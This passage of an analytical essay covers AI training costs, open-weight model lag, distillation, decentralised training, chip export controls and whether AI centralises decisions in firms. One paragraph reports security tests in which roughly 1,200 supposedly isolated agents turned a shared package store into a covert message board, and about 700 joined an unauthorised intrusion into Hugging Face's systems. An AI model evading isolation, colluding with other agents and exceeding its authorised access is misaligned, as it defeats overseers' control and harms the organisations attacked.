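| Model | Released | Operations in training | Rough cost of the run | Index score |
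|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $700 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $90 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million | 148 |

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, matched Grok 4 six months later with little more than 1% of the computation. Epoch AI marks the computation figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and its index can't reliably separate scores this close. xAI may also have used its chips inefficiently, but Moonshot used only about a tenth of the computation that GPT-5 took, too. Being the first to reach a level of ability appears to take far more computation than reaching it later.

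The table leaves out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries, and all three models are old by late 2026. Total spending is a better guide to what it costs to compete now. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for serving customers as well as training.

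Few developers earn enough to pay such bills. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI and $11 billion for six leading Chinese companies combined. Anthropic has 56% of the eight companies' total and OpenAI 34%, but the comparison omits Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute, more than three times what the six Chinese companies together earn from AI.

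Google, Alibaba and ByteDance can fund AI models with profits from other businesses, and start-ups can raise money from investors. *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites figures from the research firm Rhodium Group showing that four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, raised about 179 billion yuan (roughly $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. A company can keep competing without many customers as long as investors expect a large enough return.

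An AI developer has to keep raising money because competing gets more expensive. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer with 10% of the world's capacity would fall to about 3% if it bought nothing for a year.

### Cheaper to use, not cheaper to lead

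Once a developer has reached a level of AI ability, the price of using AI at that level falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks at different dates and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 would cost about $7.70 a year later and 59 cents after two years. Prices fall fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

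In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 75% of the questions on a test of PhD-level science, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. OpenAI built both models, so the price could fall that far without any other developer catching up. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten leading developers less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models also get cheaper at any given level of capability.

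Investor subsidies can't explain much of the fall, although one of Roodman and Bye's readers objected that AI companies sell at a loss. Even if OpenAI charged only half of what Luna cost to run, the true cost would still have fallen more than 300-fold. It is harder to answer another reader's objection that the cost of finished work also includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, which probably fall in cost much more slowly.

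These figures measure the cost of using AI, not of training it, so they don't show that new models are becoming cheaper to develop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running frontier models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, as they grow larger and reason for longer. A task that costs $100 today will cost $7.70 next year at the same quality, but may cost between $300 and $1,800 with the best model available then.

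That split appears in how companies buy AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate purchases by American businesses, although spending records show a small shift towards Chinese open-weight models. A Mozilla executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. The leading companies can keep their prices high only while their models do valuable things that the cheaper ones can't.

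### How far behind the open models are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates for different skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| General ability, open and closed models (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
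| Hacking, open and closed models (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI, September 2026) | About 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier (CAISI, April 2026) | About 8 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI estimated the general lag at about three months in October 2025, so there is no clear sign that open models are closing the gap or falling further behind. A lag in months can also mislead, because it is measured against the best model from any company. In May 2026, open models were four months behind by this measure. The gap was eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a single company might have taken twice as long to make the same progress.

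In July 2026, the gap seemed to have almost disappeared in a popular ranking of text models, but it was still large in government tests of hacking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less than it. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters ten days later. In the hacking tests, according to The Decoder, the leading American models built complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control of software) in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 built none. Kimi K3 broke into a small, weakly defended company network in only one of ten attempts.

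People who compare chat answers may not notice a gap that shows up in long, difficult work. The hacking results are a better guide than the chat ranking to who could overpower whom, but the chat ranking is more useful for judging who might lose ordinary customers.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one reason followers can catch up cheaply. A developer sends the stronger model many thousands of problems, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Copying a good solution takes little computing, even when finding it by trial and error took an enormous amount. The follower in effect benefits from the leader's fixed cost and pays only for the queries.

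On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

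The evidence so far isn't enough to determine how much distillation contributes. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American developers restrict what information their models give about attacks, so a company training on those models' answers would have less to copy. But hacking is also difficult, and a model could be weak at it for other reasons. If American developers blocked most distillation and the lag then grew well beyond its usual range, the official's view would be much better supported. If the lag hardly changed, Chinese developers' progress would be due mostly to their own research.

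A company that relies on distillation also can't get far ahead of the model it distils, and depends on what that model's developer releases. If a leading laboratory kept its best model for its own research, outsiders couldn't query it. Distillation therefore spreads the abilities of released models quickly, but offers little protection against the secret lead that Hanson imagined for UberTool.

### Who earns from an open model

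When a developer publishes a model's parameters, other companies can start selling access to it within days. On 26 August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash and began selling access at half price through OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between models and hosts. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, summarises Epoch AI's findings on what followed. A day after the release, 12 other companies were selling access to the model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Total use rose by 17%, but Z.ai's sales volume fell by about 70%.

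DeepSeek is in a similar position. Only about 8% of what customers spend on its models reaches the company, which leaves less revenue to fund the next model. Hosts that spent nothing on training can charge little more than the cost of running the model, and the developer has to match their prices or lose customers. Open release lets more companies supply AI services but makes independent development harder to fund.

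Moonshot has tried to recover some of the money through its licence. Any company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement, and Moonshot reportedly wants Microsoft, Amazon and Google to pay it up to 30% of the resulting revenue. It is unclear whether courts would enforce such a licence, because it is legally unsettled whether anyone holds copyright in a model's parameters.

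### Training without one large data centre

If many small owners could train a leading model together, the fixed cost would still be large, but no single company would have to pay it. The main obstacle is communication between the machines. In ordinary training, each machine works on different examples, and the machines combine their changes to the model after every step. For a model with ten billion parameters, stored at 32 bits each, one set of changes takes up 40 gigabytes. Sending it over a fast office connection of one gigabit a second takes over five minutes, while the calculation may take seconds. Large data centres avoid this delay by connecting their chips with very fast cables.

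Methods such as DiLoCo let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. They can also compress the changes, for instance by using 8 bits for each number. If the sites synchronise once every H steps and use b bits, they reduce the traffic by a factor of

H × 32/b

With H at 100 and b at 8, the traffic falls 400-fold, and the average delay per step falls from over five minutes to less than a second. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used roughly this method to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on machines across three continents. But the copies drift apart between synchronisations, so combining them too rarely can make the model worse.

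Each site also still needs enough memory for the whole model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes dividing the model into blocks that different machines can train separately. In a small test on Wikipedia text, a model trained this way had an error score of 1.36, close to the score of about 1.32 for an ordinarily trained model. In simulations of slow and unreliable connections, the result was almost as good as with perfect connections when 86% of updates arrived in time, but the simulated training took nearly five times as long. The result was clearly worse when only 22% arrived in time.

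The largest runs of this kind remain small. In March 2026, a project called Covenant reported training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and described the run as the largest of its kind. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is a twelfth of Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5 and about a thousandth of its figure for Grok 4. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest for AI, has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, it could do the arithmetic for Covenant's run in less than 20 minutes.

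Better methods may narrow that gap, but they will also help the companies that already lead. A company with five data centres in different states can use them as one, and it has better network connections than a group of volunteers. Training can therefore spread across more places while the same company owns all the machines.

### How governments change the distribution

Computing costs don't fall equally on every country, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one result of this in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, using satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia could use and how many chips that power would run. The site is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, but they estimate that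 its working chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Their estimates range from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range would be about 12%. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

China has plenty of electricity and land but not enough good chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 99-fold. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much usable memory as Nvidia but could still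 produce only about 11% as much computing power.

Money also contributes to the gap. Rhodium Group estimates that investment in 2026 will be about $139 billion for AI infrastructure in China and $800 billion for data centres in the United States. But Chinese companies seem able to pay for far more foreign chips than they can legally buy. Chinese trade records show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, while Malaysia's own records show only $0.6 billion going to China. Stewart describes this discrepancy as consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it isn't proof.

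Computing power is concentrated in the United States partly because of American export controls. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which wants the controls to remain. Large Chinese projects are still possible under the controls. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

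China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' use of them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

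The exemption matters because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. If Beijing removed it, or if those companies stopped publishing because other hosts took their customers, open models could quickly fall further behind even if training costs did not rise. Models that people had already downloaded would keep working but would soon be out of date.

### Development, provision and control

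Computing costs concentrate frontier AI development in a small group of companies, but they are a much weaker reason to expect a permanent monopoly. They limit how many companies can reach a new level of ability first, but not to one, because several can raise tens of billions of dollars. Others can still reach the same level within a year.

The supply of AI services is concentrated for closed models and widely spread for open ones. Closed models earn far more revenue, because customers pay most for what only the best models can do, but many companies can already offer a good model. Vincent and colleagues' second condition still limits this spread, because every host needs chips and most of the best chips come from one company, Nvidia.

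Costs are weaker evidence about who will control AI. A developer can cut off customers of a closed model but not people who run an open one themselves, so control depends largely on which kind people choose for their agents. Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost two billion on cheaper ones. Independent users could therefore control most of the world's agents while two or three companies controlled the most capable ones. Whether the majority could restrain that minority depends on how much advantage a few months of progress gives.

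### Whether the same lag matters more as AI improves

For any given task, a fixed lag should matter less as AI improves. Once an open model can translate a contract without mistakes, a better closed model adds nothing. But people also give AI longer and harder work, where small differences in reliability compound. If a model completes each step with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, it finishes n steps with probability p^n. The table compares a leader and a follower before and after both improve.

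| Length of task | Leader 98% reliable per step, follower 90% | Leader 99.9% reliable per step, follower 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 82% and 35% | 99% and 95% |
| 50 steps | 36% and 0.5% | 95% and 78% |
| 500 steps | Almost 0% for both | 61% and 8% |

After the improvement, the follower is nearly as good as the leader at the short task, but only the leader can usually finish the long one. Real systems can often notice and repair their mistakes, which narrows the gap. Even so, the calculation may explain why Kimi K3 could rank beside the best American models in conversation but complete none of the exploits.

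In a contest, a lead still matters after both sides become capable, because only relative ability counts. A company with the best hacking tools can find flaws that its rivals' tools miss, however capable those tools are. In research, the leader may use its extra months to extend its lead. A six-month lead gave a company better chat answers in 2023, but the same lead with a model that could do most AI research or disable another country's computers could determine who holds power over others.

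The lag also gives defenders time to prepare before everyone has the same tools. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A browser company can respond by shipping its fixes faster, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years cannot respond in six months, so the lag may be too short to protect it.

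## Whether AI moves decisions to the centre of organisations

Even if thousands of companies can afford good AI, each one still has to choose who inside it makes the decisions. A supermarket chain could use AI at its headquarters to set the price of milk in every branch, or use it to help each branch manager set a better price.

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the classic case for leaving such decisions to the branches, although it is about whole economies. Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much valuable knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. This knowledge can't reach a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may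 depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

That man also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought prices told him most of it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Hayek therefore thought the choice between central and local decisions depended on whether it is easier to bring local knowledge to the centre or to bring the relevant outside facts to the people on the spot. AI could make both easier, and economists now disagree about which it will help more.

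The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling later applied the argument to companies. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) recounts their view that a firm should give decision rights to whoever holds knowledge that is hard to transfer. The firm then has to make sure that those people use their authority in its interests.

### A headquarters and two cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) predicts that powerful AI will move decisions to the centre. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. First, the three agree on who will own the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the income.

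The division follows the Shapley value, a rule that gives each member the average of what they add to the group across every order in which the members could join. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third, she joins last.

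Ownership matters because it determines what each person can produce without the others. Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and her own café. Two numbers then describe the business:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. It is how many times more valuable her effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and it is at least 1.
- α (alpha) is the share of v that she could produce alone with her café, from 0 to 1.

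Leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, her reward for the extra effort is

λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés

v/6 + αv/2 if the managers own them

The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose an extra hour of her effort adds £100 when she works with headquarters but only £20 when she works alone. Then α is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6. If λ is 2, she earns about £33 for the hour when headquarters owns the café and £27 when she does, so she works harder as an employee. If λ is 1.2, she earns £20 as an employee and still £27 as an owner.

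The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, and its work on supplies or advertising may matter more than a manager's work. Central ownership could therefore be better even when λ is 1.2.

The result reverses if a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge and she can't hand that knowledge over. Owning the second café then gives headquarters nothing extra to offer the first manager, because the second manager's knowledge is missing. The first manager's reward under central ownership falls from λv/6 to v/6, which is less than she would earn as an owner, while headquarters' incentives are the same under both arrangements. Local ownership is therefore better for any λ. This is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of incentives, and it holds only while the manager can't transfer her knowledge.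 If an AI system can learn it from her sales records, headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, and the first result applies again.

### How much headquarters can take in

A headquarters that receives all the information may still be unable to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can coordinate only K of their businesses. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

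λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The table gives the threshold for a chain of ten cafés.

| Share a manager can produce alone (α) | Headquarters can coordinate 5 cafés | Headquarters can coordinate all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.49 | 1.24 |
| 0.6 | 3.47 | 1.73 |

With α at 0.2, doubling headquarters' capacity halves the coordination gain it needs, from 2.49 to 1.24. But if the chain then grows to twenty cafés and K stays at ten, the threshold returns to about 2.44, so headquarters' capacity has to grow as fast as the company to keep the threshold from rising. This condition too is sufficient but not necessary, so a chain that doesn't meet it might still do better under central ownership.

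Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour centralisation. It makes local knowledge transferable by digitising records and learning from transcripts of skilled people at work. It also raises K, because a model can read hundreds of pages at once, search large databases and answer quickly. Their argument doesn't rely on changes in λ or α, but AI could affect both. It would raise λ if it found more connections between the cafés. If it helped a manager run her café alone, it would raise α and make central ownership harder to justify.

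They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers. The last prediction does not follow from the model alone, because a company can own all its cafés and still let the managers choose the menu, and it may have good reason to. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) draws on research showing that employers may leave a decision to a person even when AI would make it more accurately, because people who expect to be overruled put less effort into their own judgement.

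### Cookies and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their predictions mostly with cases from retail. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to forecast each shop's customers and work out when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away samples. Debbi Fields, the chain's co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987, Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers chose what each shop would stock.

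Mrs. Fields and Walmart both took decisions away from their branches once they could collect the branches' information cheaply, as the model predicts. But Mrs. Fields used programmed rules and Walmart used a faster supply of sales figures, neither of which resembles the AI that the prediction is about.

The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Nearly all of this change happened before companies could use language models. Market share also doesn't measure who makes the decisions inside a firm, and a large chain can leave many of them to its branches.

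Very little of the evidence concerns recent AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Walmart's use of machine learning on its sales data and an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small shop and failed to make a profit. They acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and they leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI become more centralised.

### What might keep decisions local

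Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that could keep decisions away from the centre even if AI could make all of them. Signals take time to travel, so a trading firm puts its computers beside the exchange, and a rover on Mars has to steer itself. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, and fast-moving AI systems may create new situations faster than people can plan for them, so whoever is present when one arises may need the right to decide. The law may also require a person to make or oversee certain decisions, and people may prefer a human judge, therapist or football coach. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, but say local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

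Delay is a reason to give local machines more autonomy, but one company can still control all of them, as Waymo does with its cars. The argument from incomplete contracts is stronger where the local systems have different owners or goals. If every branch ran a copy of one model that reliably pursued headquarters' goals, headquarters wouldn't need to give the copies property as an incentive. Law and preference keep a person in the decision, but that person may be an employee who follows the company's policy.

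### Knowledge can also move outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply written to accompany their chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that they placed the hard-to-transfer knowledge in the wrong part of the company. In a franchise, much of what the local manager does is in the manual, while headquarters has the unwritten expertise in marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that expertise available to everyone, the franchisee may no longer need the franchiser. A restaurant owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers as well as a large chain does.

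He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in a challenge to develop new ideas. In the model, this sort of help raises α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6 in the chain of ten cafés, the threshold would rise from 1.24 to 1.73, even with a headquarters that could coordinate all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but think the centre will still have the advantage where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone.

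Goldfarb's example of online platforms is a greater problem for the model, in which headquarters has to own the businesses before it can coordinate them. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace provide payments, delivery and sales analysis to millions of small sellers, who own their businesses and decide what to sell. If a platform can provide most of the coordination gain, λ is no longer a reason for central ownership.

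The sellers' independence is limited, however, because a platform can raise its fees or remove a shop. The platform is in a similar position to the cloud host in Barnett's argument about rented control, and the sellers are safest when they can move elsewhere. Goldfarb accepts that AI's decentralising effect similarly depends on wide access and on competition between several developers. He also doesn't assume that decentralisation is good, because the same tools could help small groups carry out cyberattacks.

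Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that one person will build a billion-dollar company using AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a possible extension of the centralising trend, while Goldfarb answers that it could equally mean radical decentralisation. Such a company would be completely centralised internally, because one person would make every decision. How centralised the surrounding economy was would depend on how many of these companies existed and whether any of them took over its market.

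### Better workers and better coordination

One way to reconcile the two predictions is to separate how well AI does its tasks from how well AI systems work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, do this in a model of competing firms. Every firm gains from dividing its work among more people or machines, but loses some of that gain to meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. If c measures how well its members coordinate, output per member in their example is highest when the firm has

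1.75/(1 − c) − 1

members. For the specialists in the example, c is 0.75 and the best size is six. At 0.9 the best size is about 16, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once c reaches 1, a larger firm is always more productive per member than a smaller one.

The members' skill at their tasks doesn't appear in this formula, because it raises output by the same proportion at every size. If AI becomes superhuman at coding or writing but no better at coordinating, the best size of an AI firm stays the same. Firms that mix people and AI may even shrink, because each manager can do more. If AI passes the coordination threshold, a single giant firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output. Smaller firms, including ones that employ people, can survive in niche markets where there is too little demand for a giant firm's output.

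On this account, Goldfarb's prediction fits AI that is good at its tasks, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's fits AI that is also good at coordination. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think current AI is still fairly poor at coordination. They cite an estimate by Noam Brown of OpenAI that agents working together account for less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs, and that the rest come from single agents working over long periods.

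Imas and colleagues also describe security tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents discovered a shared store of software packages, turned it into a message board and posted about 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents didn't do their assigned work, although the agents did coordinate with each other. A company can't expand by adding agents like these, so the threshold that matters to its owner is how well the agents coordinate on the owner's behalf.

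Imas and colleagues call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and present their results as scenarios rather than forecasts. The model still shows why a firm's headcount can be misleading. After the giant firm has taken over a market, further progress lets it supply the same customers with fewer agents, so its headcount falls while its market share stays the same.

### Who gains when AI can act alone

None of these models varies the autonomy of AI while holding its ability fixed. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, do so in a model of expertise. Each job contains a problem, and a person with knowledge z can solve a share z of all problems. A worker who gets stuck can ask an expert, called a solver, and every question takes up a fraction h of the time the solver has. One solver can therefore support

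n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. If h is a half, a solver can support four workers who can each handle half of their problems, or eight who can handle three quarters.

An autonomous AI in this model can do jobs and answer questions. A non-autonomous AI with the same knowledge is a tool AI, because it can only answer questions. Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with an example in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, h is one half, a basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and an advanced AI can solve 85%. Solving their equations with those values gives the earnings below, where 1 is the value of a completed job.

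| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable person does best with AI that only gives advice, because it helps her with hard problems and doesn't compete for her job. A basic autonomous AI makes her worse off than no AI, because it competes for her job and draws away the best experts, who earn more by supervising machines. Those experts do best when AI is autonomous, since each can direct a team of agents that handles the routine work. With an advanced AI, one expert can support about 13 agents. People who know the same things as an autonomous AI always lose, because it is a perfect substitute for them.

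Total output is higher when AI is autonomous than when it can only advise, because much of the available compute sits idle when AI only advises. Idle compute earns no rent, so people then receive everything the economy produces. When AI is autonomous, the owners of compute take part of the larger total. Ide and Talamàs see this as a trade-off between output and equality for anyone who regulates AI's autonomy.

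Two AI systems with the same knowledge can move income, and possibly influence, in opposite directions. Advice-only AI makes junior staff less dependent on the experts above them, while autonomous AI makes the experts more valuable. The trade-off may be less steep than the model implies, because in the model an unsolved problem only wastes time, whereas a real agent can do damage, such as deleting a customer's records. The model also assumes that every firm can rent the same AI at a competitive price, so it can't show how the gains would change if one supplier controlled the AI.

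There is some evidence for both patterns. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant helped the less skilled staff most. They also cite data showing that, after ChatGPT's release, American job advertisements for entry-level office work fell and those for executives rose.

### New firms since ChatGPT

Recent data on start-ups fit the prediction that firms will be smaller. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. It estimates that a start-up whose tasks were all exposed to generative AI would have cut employment by 8% after ChatGPT's release. The average start-up had 31% of its tasks exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. The losses were mainly among junior staff. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, the number of new start-ups rose by 6%, the average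 start-up became 4% smaller, and total start-up employment hardly changed.

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found a larger increase. Industries with high exposure to generative AI had 20% more new start-ups than those with low exposure, and many of the new companies were outside the usual centres of venture capital. Exposed start-ups had about 25% fewer employees, yet employment in new firms rose by 7%. The estimate of start-up size comes from a database of innovative companies, while the employment figure comes from census records that cover new firms in general. If all the figures described the same companies, 20% more firms with 25% fewer employees each would mean 10% fewer jobs.

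The pattern is similar in China. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared small areas of the country using company registrations up to the end of 2024. In areas with more AI expertise, the number of new firms rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and small firms accounted for all of the increase.

More new firms don't necessarily threaten the leading ones. *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users rank new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially by people working alone. Teams still dominated the top ranks, so AI seems to have helped individuals more with entering a market than with succeeding in it.

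The new firms have not visibly changed employment across the economy either. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used American records of jobs gained and lost up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to language models gained no more jobs at newly opened workplaces than other industries in the same sector, and did not clearly lose more at existing ones. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the company micro1, point out that their model predicts this result if AI spreads gradually, but that the same result would appear if AI had no effect. Only 24% of American employers were using AI by October 2026.

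The computing era suggests that AI's full effect could take decades, and that many new firms can form even as large firms gain market share. By 1998, firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later provided 42% of American payroll jobs, according to Esposito and Zhang. Over much of the same period, the largest retailers took sales from small shops. If many small AI companies start up, a few of them could likewise become very large.

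These studies count firms and jobs, so they can't show whether managers have gained or lost discretion. Gupta and colleagues found that AI exposure raised the share of senior and managerial positions by half a percentage point, but people in those positions may have no say over what an AI system does. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) cites evidence that heavy users of AI take on a wider range of tasks and spend more time checking its output, but this doesn't show who makes the final decision either.

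*From Automation to Augmentation* suggests more direct measures, such as whether AI's recommendations go to front-line staff or to a supervisor, whether front-line staff can act on the recommendations themselves, and how the company resolves disagreements between staff and AI. A café chain could record how often its managers depart from the central plan before and after it adopts AI. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, managers should depart from the plan less often as the system improves. If Goldfarb is right, more managers should leave to open their own cafés.

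## Whether limiting autonomy requires concentrating control

A company can decide how much its AI may do without approval, but it can't decide this for its rivals. When many companies compete, each has a reason to drop human checks before the others do. A single company or government that controlled all advanced AI could keep the checks without losing anything to a competitor, but nobody else could then restrain it. People who fear both runaway AI and a dictatorship built on AI therefore seem to face a dilemma in which reducing either risk increases the other.

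The dilemma is serious if rivals can hold back only by merging. It is much weaker if they can hold back and stay separate.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitive half of the dilemma mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the precautions include human approval, a team that cuts them gives its AI more autonomy.

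Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

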